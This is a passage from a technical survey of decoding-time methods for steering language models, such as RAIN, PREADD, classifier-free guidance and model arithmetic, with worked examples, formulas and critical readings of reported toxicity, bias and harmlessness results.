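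Their method, CognacGen, has GPT2-XL find the words that would break the rule. Suppose the rule is to avoid wine. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of asking:

- **Yes/no question:** The model writes ahead until it has a complete name, such as "pinot noir", and then answers whether pinot noir is a type of wine. If "yes" is likelier than "no", the program penalises the tokens of that name.
- **Likeliest tokens:** The program asks for examples of wine and penalises the 40 tokens most likely to begin the answer.
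- **Written list:** The model writes out a list of wines. The program stores the names as a branching tree of tokens, so that it penalises "noir" only after "pinot".

The program asks about the topic in the same way, but raises those tokens instead:

new score(*t*) = score(*t*) + α × topic(*t*) − β × constraint(*t*)

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. The other two terms are 1 if the token *t* is on the relevant list and 0 otherwise. With β at 3, for example, a forbidden token's probability falls to about a twentieth of its original value before rescaling. Every forbidden token gets the same penalty, however sure the model was about it.

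These questions require a known topic and constraint. To handle freely worded instructions, Chen and colleagues therefore trained a prefix, a set of numbers that the model processes before the prompt. With this prefix, GPT2-XL produces the lists directly from the full instruction. They trained the prefix on lists that GPT2-XL had generated, so no human-written lists were needed, and they kept the model's original parameters fixed.

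The table shows the percentage of outputs that stayed on topic and obeyed the constraint, when the program received both as separate words:

| Method | WordNet | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Further training with topic and constraint labels | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| Self-debiasing | 24.2 | 19.8 |
| CognacGen, yes/no question | 28.0 | 22.8 |
| CognacGen, likeliest tokens | 36.0 | 25.4 |
| CognacGen, written list | 36.2 | 35.8 |

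The yes/no question was the weakest of the three. On WordNet, it broke the constraint more often than self-debiasing did (39.8% against 26.6%), and did better overall only because it stayed on topic more often.

With full instructions and the trained prefix, CognacGen scored 32.4 on WordNet and 31.8 on Wikidata. GPT-3, with over 100 times as many parameters, scored 22.4 and 20.2. But InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 49.0 and 41.9 without any steering.

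Chen and colleagues also replaced the model's lists with correct ones from Wikidata. This raised the Wikidata score from 35.8 to 73.0 and cut violations from 14.2% to 0.4%. More than half of the failures therefore came from gaps in GPT2-XL's answers, and the penalty worked well when the list was right.

### RAIN

CognacGen judges words or short names. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the model judge longer pieces of its answer and go back if it rates the result poorly. The method needs no training and builds a tree in which each branch is a "token set", a short run of tokens that could come next.

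The model generates several token sets that could continue the text so far. The program follows one of them and prompts the model to judge whether the response up to that point is harmful, with "harmless" and "harmful" as options A and B. It then repeats the question with the options swapped and averages the two answers, counting "harmless" as +1 and "harmful" as −1. If the model always answers "A", its bias toward that letter cancels out and the score is 0.

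Each branch has a value *v*, the average score of all the texts judged so far that begin with it, and a visit count *n*. After each verdict, the program updates every branch on the path it took. The model then proposes continuations of the text it has just judged, and the program rewinds to the start of the tree for another search. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest total:

*v* + *c* × *p* × √(visits to all branches at the fork) / (1 + *n*)

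Here *p* is the probability of the token set under the model. The second term favours likely branches that the program has rarely tried, so one bad verdict does not rule a branch out forever. The constant *c* sets the weight of this term, and Li and colleagues used 2.

#### A small example

Suppose a user asks how to rob a bank. The model proposes "First, find", with a probability of 0.7, and "Robbing a bank is", with 0.3. Four searches might go as follows, with visit counts in parentheses:

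| Search | Text judged | Score | Value of "First, find" | Value of "Robbing a bank is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First, find | −1 | −1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | Robbing a bank is | +1 | −1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 3 | Robbing a bank is easier than you think | −1 | −1 (1) | 0 (2) |
| 4 | Robbing a bank is a serious crime | +1 | −1 (1) | 0.33 (3) |

The first search takes the more likely branch, "First, find". Before the second search, the total for that branch is −1 + 2 × 0.7 × 1/2 = −0.3, and the total for "Robbing a bank is" is 0 + 2 × 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.6, so the program switches to the latter. The third search finds a harmful continuation of "Robbing a bank is", which lowers that branch's value to 0. Before the fourth search, the totals are 0.21 for "First, find" and 0.35 for "Robbing a bank is", so the program stays with "Robbing a bank is" but tries a different continuation.

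The search ends once the most visited branch has a high enough value, or after a maximum number of rounds. The program then adds that branch to the text and starts a new search from there. Here it would add "Robbing a bank is", which has three visits, rather than "First, find", which has one, even though the model originally preferred "First, find".

Two further steps save time. The program also applies each verdict, with a small weight, to other branches at the same fork that have a similar meaning. It measures similarity with Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained model. If all the branches at a fork are alike and have low values, the model proposes another branch.

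#### Results by model size

Li and colleagues mainly tested base models from Meta's LLaMA family. The prompts were sensitive questions from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless. For comparison, they had the model write 500 complete answers and pick the best one itself.

| Model | Accuracy of its verdicts | Harmless, one answer | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
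|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

The larger models were much better judges. Accuracy was about 60% for the two models with 13 billion parameters, 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters, gained nothing from RAIN. The method made small models slightly less helpful, but this effect shrank as the models got larger.

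Choosing the best of 500 answers probably worked poorly because the model failed to recognise the good ones. Li and colleagues attributed the poor results to the enormous number of possible texts, but most single answers were already harmless, so for most questions the 500 must have included plenty of good ones. RAIN uses the same judge but averages its scores over many related continuations, which may be why individual mistakes have less effect.

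The gain of about 5 points for the 7B models is harder to explain, since their verdicts were barely better than chance. Part of it may come from the search itself, which moves the model away from its most likely answer whatever the verdicts are based on. Random letters reduced toxicity in self-debiasing, perhaps for a similar reason. Running RAIN with random scores would show how much the verdicts contribute.

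GPT-4 also supplied the reference labels for the accuracy figures, so its errors affect most of these results. As a check, ten people rated answers from LLaMA-2 13B. They found 89.5% harmless without RAIN and 96.6% with it, while GPT-4 found 91.1% and 98.3%. GPT-4 was slightly more lenient, but the improvement was about 7 percentage points in both sets of ratings.

RAIN can also steer text towards an attribute such as positive sentiment. When LLaMA 7B continued movie reviews, RAIN raised the share of continuations with positive sentiment from 62.1% to 82.1%. This is much larger than the same model's gain in harmlessness, perhaps because sentiment is easier to recognise.

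Generation took about four times as long as usual for the three largest models, whereas writing 500 answers takes 500 times as long. Safer models added less time, since their searches can end sooner.

### Checking at regular intervals

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, kept the rewinding but dropped the tree search. Every 32 tokens, their program puts the draft into a prompt ending "The text [draft] is" and compares the model's probabilities for "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmful" is more likely, the program deletes everything written since the last check the draft passed, and the model tries again.

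Phan and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and other harmful requests. The share that succeeded fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 89.7% to 5.6% for the base version of the same model, so the method does not depend on instruction tuning. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The judging is zero-shot, but to save computation they trained a small network on examples of harmful and harmless prompts to predict how many checks each prompt needs.

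Checking first also allows harmless text to stay unchanged. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *CARE*, using a separate guard model (a classifier for unsafe text) as the judge. When they steered every token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from an unsafe model's predictions, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the responses became much less useful, winning almost none of their comparisons with GPT-4o's. When they steered only the passages the guard flagged, 4.6% of responses were harmful and the win rate was 49.6%.

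Their own method did slightly better, with 4.5% and 56.0%. It deletes the flagged passage and has the model write a short self-criticism, beginning with an apology, before it continues. The user sees none of the deleted text, because the program holds back the latest 40 tokens until they pass the check. Value-filtered decoding, introduced in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), is also meant to leave safe text unchanged.

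### Safe beam search

Asking the model a question at every token would be slow. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead added a special warning token to the model's vocabulary. While training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they inserted this token at random places in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of the passages' length. The model learned to predict the token in unsafe contexts, so the token's probability works as a harm score.

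Safe beam search adds a filter to ordinary beam search. For each candidate text, the program looks up the probability that the warning token comes next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities and keeps the most likely of the rest. If four candidates have warning probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, it discards the first two. Because it always discards half, it would also discard two of four harmless candidates and keep two of four harmful ones.

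Maini and colleagues tested the models after safety training followed by further training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with ordinary pretraining and 8.4% with the complete method. Changes to the training data, such as rewriting unsafe web pages as educational material and adding examples of refusals, lowered the rate to 20.0% on their own, so the warning token and the search can account for at most the remaining 11.6 points.

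This is no longer zero-shot recognition. Maini and colleagues chose which passages to mark using other language models and a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. The method also worked less well when they waited until instruction tuning to introduce the warning token, and about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded.

### Checking claim by claim

Checking at fixed intervals can cut a sentence in half, which makes it harder to judge. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead checks the text after each claim, which in practice means roughly each sentence. A claim counts as finished when the model gives a high probability to a full stop or a line break. A separate guard model then scores the risk of the text so far. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the latest claim and the model writes a new one. After too many failed attempts, the program adds random noise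 to the model's internal state to vary its output.

Each text took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the program stored the guard's earlier calculations. Writing ten complete texts and picking the safest took over 40 seconds and gave riskier results.

Kang and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on risk. They run the method on a sample of prompts and use the average risk score to calculate a limit that should hold for similar prompts at a chosen level of confidence. The limit applies to the risk scores given by the guard model, so the output could still contain harmful text that the guard fails to detect.

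Checking claim by claim does not, in general, give the same mix of texts as writing complete texts and discarding the unsafe ones, although the paper also presents a proof that it does. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with sentence A or sentence B, both harmless. After A, every continuation is safe, but after B, only one in ten is. Among complete texts that pass, ten out of eleven begin with A. A program that rewrites only the latest claim keeps whichever opening it wrote, so half of its texts begin with B. RAIN partly avoids this problem by looking ahead before it commits to a branch.

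### Self-correction without rewinding

An approach that needs less computation is to let the model finish its answer and then ask it to find and correct any bias. *Self-Debias* reports that this often backfires. The paper tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six tests of bias, one of science questions and one of maths. Every model's average score fell, by 6.5 to 13.5 points. The largest single drop was for Qwen3-8B, from 72.4 to 20.6 on a bias test built from Jigsaw's data.

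Not every score fell; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 33.5 to 57.8 on UnQover, a test of stereotypes in question answering. The researchers also found that models asked to correct themselves often refused to answer or wrote something incoherent, so a lower score does not always mean more stereotyping.

*Self-Debias* also tested whether detecting a bias leads a model to correct it. The researchers made a model begin its reasoning with a stereotype, for instance that a chief executive must be dominant and should therefore be a man. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the model then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", as if to reconsider, but it usually still reached the biased conclusion.

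The likely reason is that each new token depends on all the text before it, so a biased step makes further bias more likely, even if the model has flagged that step. Rewinding avoids this by deleting the flagged text. This may be why RAIN and the method of Phan and colleagues perform better, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

### Turning judgements into training data

*Self-Debias* addresses this problem by training the model on examples of biased reasoning and its correction. The first examples came from labelled questions with explanations by GPT-4o. Later ones came from the model's own corrections, which the researchers kept only if the answer had stopped changing from one round to the next. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 77.5 to 81.7. Asking the trained model to correct itself then added 0.4 points, whereas the same step had lowered the original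 model's score by 13.5 points.

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, did without labels or a second model. They had each model list words that often signalled toxicity in its own writing. When one of these words came up during generation, the model judged the sentence and rewrote it if necessary. They then trained the model to prefer its rewritten sentences to the originals. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs according to Perspective, along with the results of training on ParaDetox, a set of rewrites by people:

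| Model | Before training | Trained on ParaDetox | Trained on its own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7 | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1 | 33.6 | 13.7 |

The models' own rewrites worked best in all three cases, and scores on a general knowledge test did not fall. But the training and test prompts both came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, and this overlap may have favoured the models' own rewrites over ParaDetox. Training also reduced toxicity less than rewriting did. Perspective rated almost none of the rewritten sentences as toxic, but it still rated one in five outputs from the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as toxic.

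Zhang and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models because these were better judges. On ToxiGen, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless texts, while the instruction-tuned version wrongly flagged 1.1%. Neither version missed any toxic texts. Phan and colleagues asked the same base model a different question, so their method may produce fewer false alarms. If it produces as many, the program would often delete harmless text and make the model write it again.

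## Contrasting two prompts with adjustable strength (2023 onwards)

Prompt contrast steers the choice of each token, whereas a program that has the model judge its own drafts can act only after the model has written something bad. Like self-debiasing, prompt contrast compares the next-token distributions that a model gives with and without a description of the attribute. It differs in using log-probabilities for the comparison and a single number to set both the direction and the strength of the steering. Several groups have used nearly the same formula since 2023, under different names.

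### The formula

For each candidate token *t*, the program calculates:

new log P(t) = log P(t | text) + γ × [log P(t | description + text) − log P(t | text)]

It then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. The number γ (gamma) is the guidance strength. At 0, the description has no effect. At 1, the plain terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary result of putting the description in front of the text. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect of the description, and negative values reverse it. Without logarithms, the rule is:

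new P(t) ∝ P(t | text) × [P(t | description + text) / P(t | text)]^γ

In the earlier example, the text was "My boss is a" and the description was of rude language. Different strengths give these probabilities:

| Token | −2 | −1 | 0 (plain) | 1 (description in front) | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genius | 0.818 | 0.687 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.148 |
| moron | 0.064 | 0.148 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.687 |
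| pilot | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.165 |

Self-debiasing with λ at 10 lowered "moron" further, to 0.055, but kept "genius" 2.5 times as likely as "pilot". With prompt contrast at −1, "genius" became about four times as likely as "pilot", because the rule also boosts words that the description makes less likely.

The main advantage of prompt contrast over self-debiasing is that it suppresses rare harmful words more strongly. If the description raises a slur's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, a strength of −1 divides the plain probability by 20 before rescaling, whereas self-debiasing with λ at 10 leaves 83% of it. Prompt contrast also has a larger effect when a harmful word is almost certain. Suppose the description raises such a word from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowers the only alternative from 0.05 to 0.01. A strength of −1 reduces the harmful word to 0.78, mainly because it multiplies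 the alternative's probability by five before rescaling. Self-debiasing with λ at 10 reduces it only to 0.93.

### Why the difference acts as a classifier

The rule behind guided generation came from writing the same probability in two ways. Rearranging that equation gives:

P(t | text, a) / P(t | text) = P(a | text + t) / P(a | text)

If the description only conditions the model on the text having attribute *a*, the left side is the ratio in the prompt-contrast formula. The right side is the factor by which the token changes the probability that the text has the attribute. In the example, the ratio for "moron" is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. If "My boss is a" had a 30% chance of being the start of a rude text, adding "moron" would raise this to 50%, adding "genius" would lower it to 18%, and adding "pilot" would leave it at 30%.

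Two runs of the model therefore classify every possible next token at once, and the formula reduces to P(t | text) × P(a | text + t)^γ. This is the same rule used for steering with a trained classifier, including the optional exponent γ, except that a description replaces the classifier.

Adding up the differences in log-probability over a whole text gives log P(text | description) − log P(text). In generative classification, the second prompt denies the attribute instead of omitting it, so the sum is the logarithm of the odds that the text has the attribute. For "You disgust me", the sum is 1.10, which gives odds of e^1.10, or 3 to 1, matching the earlier probability of 0.75. Prompt contrast thus chooses words using the same kind of evidence that Wang and Chang added up to classify posts, a task on which GPT-2 performed close to chance.

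### Where the Bayes reading breaks down

In practice, changing the description in a prompt changes more than the attribute. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which is about contrasting a model's internal states, lists length, syntax, shared words and answer format as common differences between two sets of prompts. The measured difference may reflect these instead of the intended concept. The two runs may also be inconsistent with each other. If a text has a 30% chance of being rude, no word can multiply that chance by more than 3.3, since a probability cannot exceed 100%, but the model can still return a ratio of 20.

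Bayes' rule justifies only a strength of 1, even with a perfect description. *WoRD* (2026), which uses guidance to infer where a moving agent is heading, also notes this.

Negative values are a problem because, to avoid rudeness, the program should instead use the probability that the text is *not* rude, which is one minus the probability that it is. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) makes this point about image generators. In the example, this correction would give "moron" a probability of 0.214 instead of 0.148.

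A strength of −1 can reduce a word's probability too much or too little. If a word raises the chance of a toxic text from 1% to 2%, its probability is halved, although the text is still almost certainly harmless and the correct reduction is about 1%. If a word raises the chance from 50% to 95%, its probability is divided by 1.9 when it should be divided by 10. The proposed remedy is to increase the strength as the unwanted attribute becomes more likely. But *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that when the attribute's probability is close to 1, small errors in estimating it change the strength enormously.

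The program also rescales after every token, which gives different results from applying the formula to whole texts. Suppose a text can begin with "Well" or "Honestly", each with a probability of 0.5 under both prompts. After "Well", the two prompts also agree on the next word. After "Honestly", two next words are possible, each with a plain probability of 0.5, but their prompted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. At a strength of 2, applying the formula to whole texts would start 62% of them with "Honestly", because the description makes one of its continuations much more likely. Applying the formula token by token keeps the share at 50%.

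Correcting this would require adding up scores for every possible text. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) avoids that impossible sum by rescaling token by token. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved that two standard ways of generating images with guidance also fail to produce the distribution that the formula suggests. According to *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025), some newer methods aim for that distribution by keeping many weighted samples at once.

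There is still a reason to use strengths above 1. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that a model rarely sees any particular prompt in training, so its prompted distribution stays too close to the plain one. If the prompt shifts the log-probabilities only half as far as it should, a strength of 2 corrects them. In practice, researchers choose the strength by trial and error.

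### PREADD

*PreAdD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) tested the formula on toxicity, gender bias and sentiment. The trained baseline was FUDGE, which Yang and Klein had also created. The main model was OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta.

The toxicity experiments used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the 1,000 most toxic ones, with a strength of −1. One version of PREADD put a fixed line in front of the prompt, announcing text with stereotypes, threats, sexual content or swearing. The other used a toxic sentence similar to the prompt, chosen from a collection of 1,000. Building this collection requires toxicity scores, so the second version is not strictly zero-shot. FUDGE used a small OPT model trained on the toxicity labels in RealToxicityPrompts.

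The table shows the average Perspective score of the continuations, and their perplexity according to GPT-3:

| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, unsteered | 0.152 | 0.375 | 62.9 |
| Told not to be toxic | 0.200 | 0.441 | 66.3 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 26.6 |
| PREADD, fixed line | 0.134 | 0.299 | 69.1 |
| PREADD, similar toxic sentence | 0.122 | 0.326 | 75.5 |

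Telling the model not to be toxic made its output more toxic, as Schick and colleagues had predicted for base models. PREADD used almost the same words and lowered toxicity on the toxic prompts by 20%. On random prompts, FUDGE scored slightly better than the fixed prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

FUDGE's perplexity is low largely because it sampled from only the 100 most likely tokens, while the other methods sampled from the whole vocabulary. Pei and colleagues did not run the unsteered model with the same restriction, so it is unclear how much the restriction affected FUDGE's toxicity. They also did not test random letters as the prefix, so some of PREADD's effect could come from disturbing the model's most likely words, as some of self-debiasing's effect did. On a second model, GPT-J-6B, the fixed line lowered toxicity by 11%.

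Human raters confirmed the reduction on toxic prompts, judging 56.0% of 400 unsteered continuations toxic and 43.8% of 400 from PREADD. The share they considered fluent fell from 61.5% to 56.5%, and the share they considered relevant rose from 55.5% to 60.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. In a pilot with 100 direct comparisons, raters more often preferred the unsteered text for both fluency and relevance. Pei and colleagues thought direct comparison exaggerated slight differences.

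#### Gender bias

For the gender test, Pei and colleagues took sentences from WinoBias, a dataset covering 40 occupations, and cut each one off just before a pronoun such as "she" or "his". They then measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5. The average distance was 0.201 for plain OPT-6.7B, 0.254 with a prompt to avoid stereotypes, and 0.157 with PREADD. FUDGE, trained on only 792 examples, made no difference.

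The results for individual occupations are less encouraging. PREADD raised the probability of a female pronoun for 33 of the 40 occupations. This brought construction workers (0.226 to 0.460) and mechanics (0.276 to 0.514) closer to 0.5, since the model had strongly favoured male pronouns for them. But the model already favoured female pronouns for ten occupations, and eight of these moved further from 0.5, including supervisors (0.559 to 0.682). Much of the improvement therefore came from a general shift towards female pronouns rather than from weaker stereotypes.

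#### Sentiment and the limits of strength

In the sentiment task, the model had to continue the opening of a movie review with the opposite sentiment. At a strength of 2, PREADD turned positive reviews negative 63.1% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the unsteered model, 30.7% for the model with the description placed before the review, and 53.2% for FUDGE. Perplexity rose from 51.3 without steering to 68.4 with PREADD.

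Pei and colleagues also varied the strength. The values in the table are negative for toxicity and positive for sentiment:

| Size of strength | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity | Sentiment success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 | 69.1 | 41.2% | 56.0 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 83.3 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.253 | 82.3 | 61.2% | 73.1 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 96.6 | 46.6% | 88.3 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 198.4 | 47.8% | 194.4 |

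Beyond a strength of about 2.5 in magnitude, the text tends to degenerate. Toxicity keeps falling, but nonsense is rarely toxic. The text probably degenerates because the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be huge. Suppose a nonsense token has a plain probability of 0.0001 and the description lowers it to 0.000001. At a strength of −1, its score before rescaling is 0.01. At −2.5, it is 10, which may exceed the combined score of all the sensible words. Pei and colleagues suggested discarding unlikely tokens before applying the formula, as DExperts does.

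At a strength of 1, PREADD's sentiment result should by definition match the 30.7% from putting the description in front of the prompt. Instead it is 41.2%, a larger gap than chance would normally produce with 1,000 prompts. Something else in the set-up may have differed, so PREADD's advantage over ordinary prompting may be smaller than it appears.

### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators had used the same formula since 2022, under the name classifier-free guidance. Earlier image generators needed a separate classifier to steer them towards a label. Classifier-free guidance instead compares the generator's predictions with and without the label or caption, so the generator must be trained on both cases. A language model needs no such training, because it can already continue a text with or without a prompt before it.

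*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used classifier-free guidance to make language models follow their prompts more closely. The attribute here is whether the text fits the prompt. The method compares the model's predictions given the full prompt with its predictions when most or all of the prompt is left out, and the difference shows which words the prompt makes more likely. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", the words that gained most included "dragons" and "Cathedral", and those that lost most included "Queensland" and "1913".

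With a strength of 1.5, most scores on standard benchmarks improved. The largest gains were on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, while PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 77.9%. But all the LLaMA models got worse on two question-answering tests, BoolQ and TriviaQA, and every model Sanchez and colleagues tested got worse on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

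Guidance runs the model twice per token, so the fair comparison is with a model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on five of nine tasks. Guidance was better on two of the others, and the larger model on the remaining two. They concluded that guidance is generally as good as doubling the model's size, which slightly overstates the result, because a non-significant difference does not prove that two methods are equally good.

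Stronger guidance also makes the output less varied. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a model with 350 million parameters solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at 2. Given 100 attempts per task, the share it solved at least once fell from 22.0% without guidance to 20.1% at 1.1 and 17.6% at 2. Guidance concentrated the probability on fewer answers, which helps if the most likely answer is right but removes some of the rarer correct answers.

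Sanchez and colleagues also contrasted a chatbot's default instruction with an edited one, such as a request for a sad reply. At a strength of 3, people thought the guided answer followed the edited instruction better in 75% of comparisons.

Despite these results, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the technique is not widely used for text generation, and applies it to reinforcement learning instead. *OGLS-SD* (2026) also uses the formula for training. It contrasts a model's predictions given correct solutions to a problem with its predictions given incorrect ones, and trains a reasoning model on the result.

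### Model arithmetic

In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) generalised the formula to any number of prompts, models and classifiers. They write M for the plain model and M_toxic for the same model with a description of toxic text. PREADD is then, for example, M − 0.6 M_toxic. The program adds the log-probabilities with these weights and divides by the sum of the weights, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This gives 2.5 M − 1.5 M_toxic, which is prompt contrast with a strength of −1.5.

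#### The optimality theorem

Their theorem describes what such a combination achieves. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all tokens of P(t) × log [P(t) / Q(t)]

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For given distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the theorem finds the P that minimises:

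w₁ × KL(P, Q₁) + w₂ × KL(P, Q₂) + …

The solution is the weighted average of the log-probabilities, normalized as usual. To prove this, Dekoninck and colleagues collect the logarithms into a single term. The expression then equals the total weight times the divergence between P and that weighted average, plus a constant, so it is smallest when the two are the same. The total weight must be positive, because otherwise the best P would be as far as possible from the average, and the problem would have no useful solution.

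M − 0.6 M_toxic is therefore the best compromise between staying close to the plain model and moving away from the toxic one, with the second goal weighted at 0.6. This gives negative strengths a clear meaning, which Bayes' rule does not. But the theorem only concerns distance from the distribution that the description produces, so it cannot guarantee less toxic text if that distribution doesn't match the description.

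#### The union operator

Subtracting M_toxic changes the probabilities of all words, including those like "pilot" that are unrelated to the attribute. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore introduced the union of two distributions, which takes the higher of the two probabilities for each token. In M − 0.6 union(M_toxic, M), a token that the description makes less likely has its plain probability in both terms, so its probability stays the same before rescaling. Only tokens that the description makes more likely lose probability. In the example, "genius" gets 0.596, "moron" 0.166 and "pilot" 0.238, so "genius" is still 2.5 times as likely as "pilot".

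This restores the one-sided rule of self-debiasing but uses ratios instead of differences. Nonsense tokens that the description makes less likely no longer gain probability, so steering can be much stronger. Dekoninck and colleagues used a weight of 0.96, which becomes a strength of −24 for the affected tokens after dividing by 1 − 0.96. At that strength, a word that the description makes just 10% likelier loses about 90% of its probability.

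Union is also useful for combining styles. When Dekoninck and colleagues averaged a chatbot told to be human with one told to be an alien, the answer sounded mostly human. The union of the two sounded like both, because a word needs a high probability under only one of the prompts to be likely in the union.

#### Toxicity results

For toxicity, three models wrote replies to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's /pol/ forum. The table shows average Perspective scores and, for two of the models, perplexity according to the unsteered model:

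| Method | Toxicity, Llama-2-13b | Perplexity | Toxicity, Pythia-12b | Perplexity | Toxicity, MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 | 13.5 | 0.264 | 22.9 | 0.269 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 | 15.5 | 0.230 | 27.7 | 0.253 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 14.7 | 0.212 | 24.4 | 0.241 |
| PREADD, strength −1.5 | 0.208 | 12.7 | 0.183 | 32.4 | 0.190 |
| Union, weight 0.96 | 0.201 | 11.1 | 0.170 | 22.9 | 0.193 |
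| Union and trained classifier | 0.172 | 11.4 | 0.148 | 23.9 | 0.174 |

Union reduced toxicity about as much as PREADD or slightly more, with lower perplexity. In GPT-4's comparisons of the replies for toxicity and relevance, union beat PREADD 40% to 38% for Llama-2-13b and 41% to 33% for Pythia-12b, with the rest tied. Self-debiasing performed worst, but Dekoninck and colleagues tried it only at λ = 10, the mildest setting in the original experiments. Adding a trained classifier helped every model, so descriptions evidently did not capture everything a classifier learns from labels.

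Self-debiasing did not reduce toxicity in any of four sizes of GPT-2. How the other methods compared depended on model size. For the smallest model, FUDGE had a toxicity score of 0.27, slightly better than PREADD and union at 0.28, but union did better than FUDGE for the two largest. Dekoninck and colleagues attributed the difference to the smallest model's weaker ability to interpret the description. FUDGE depends less on this ability because it uses a separate classifier.

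#### Faster sampling

To reduce the computation needed for the extra runs, Dekoninck and colleagues used speculative sampling, in which a faster model proposes several tokens and a slower one checks them all in a single run. They used part of the formula to propose tokens and the full formula to check them.

If the full formula gives a proposed token at least as high a probability as the partial one, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the full formula's probability divided by the partial one's. After a rejection, the program discards the proposals that followed and draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the full formula than under the partial one. The final text has exactly the same distribution as text generated with the full formula alone.

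In the example with a strength of −1, the program would keep "pilot" 82% of the time, "moron" 49% of the time and "genius" always, so it would keep about 81% of the plain model's proposals overall. Stronger steering lowers this share, so speculative sampling saves less time. With Llama-2-13b-Chat, a formula with one extra prompt took 30 to 33 milliseconds per token with speculative sampling and about 49 without it, compared with 25 for the unsteered model.

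### Context Steering

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) adapts answers to a user by contrasting two prompts. One includes a fact about the person, such as "I am a toddler", and the other leaves it out. In one study, Llama 2 7B Chat described films to people said to like a certain genre. The 15 participants rated the descriptions as more personal as the strength rose from 0 to 4, with a correlation of 0.67. He and colleagues typically ran into numerical problems at strengths of 5 and above.

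Personalisation can go too far. At the highest strength, the model's answer to a comedy fan described humorous exchanges and comic relief in *Blade Runner 2049*, which is not a comedy. Participants rated only how personal the answers were. In a separate test with science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at a strength of 4.

Negative strengths worked less well. Steering away from "I am weak in STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) did not make the model treat the user as an expert. As He and colleagues pointed out, the statement has many possible opposites, including being average at science or good at art.

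#### Inferring the hidden context

He and colleagues also used the method in reverse to estimate which strength or context most probably produced a given text. In the boss example, if all five strengths in the first table are equally likely beforehand and the next word is "moron", the probability of a strength of 2 rises from 20% to 40%, because that strength gives "moron" a higher probability than the others do.

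Using a single context can skew this calculation. For example, "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes any text about science more likely, because the context mentions the subject. He and colleagues therefore recommend contrasting it with "I am of high STEM proficiency", so that the shared topic cancels out.

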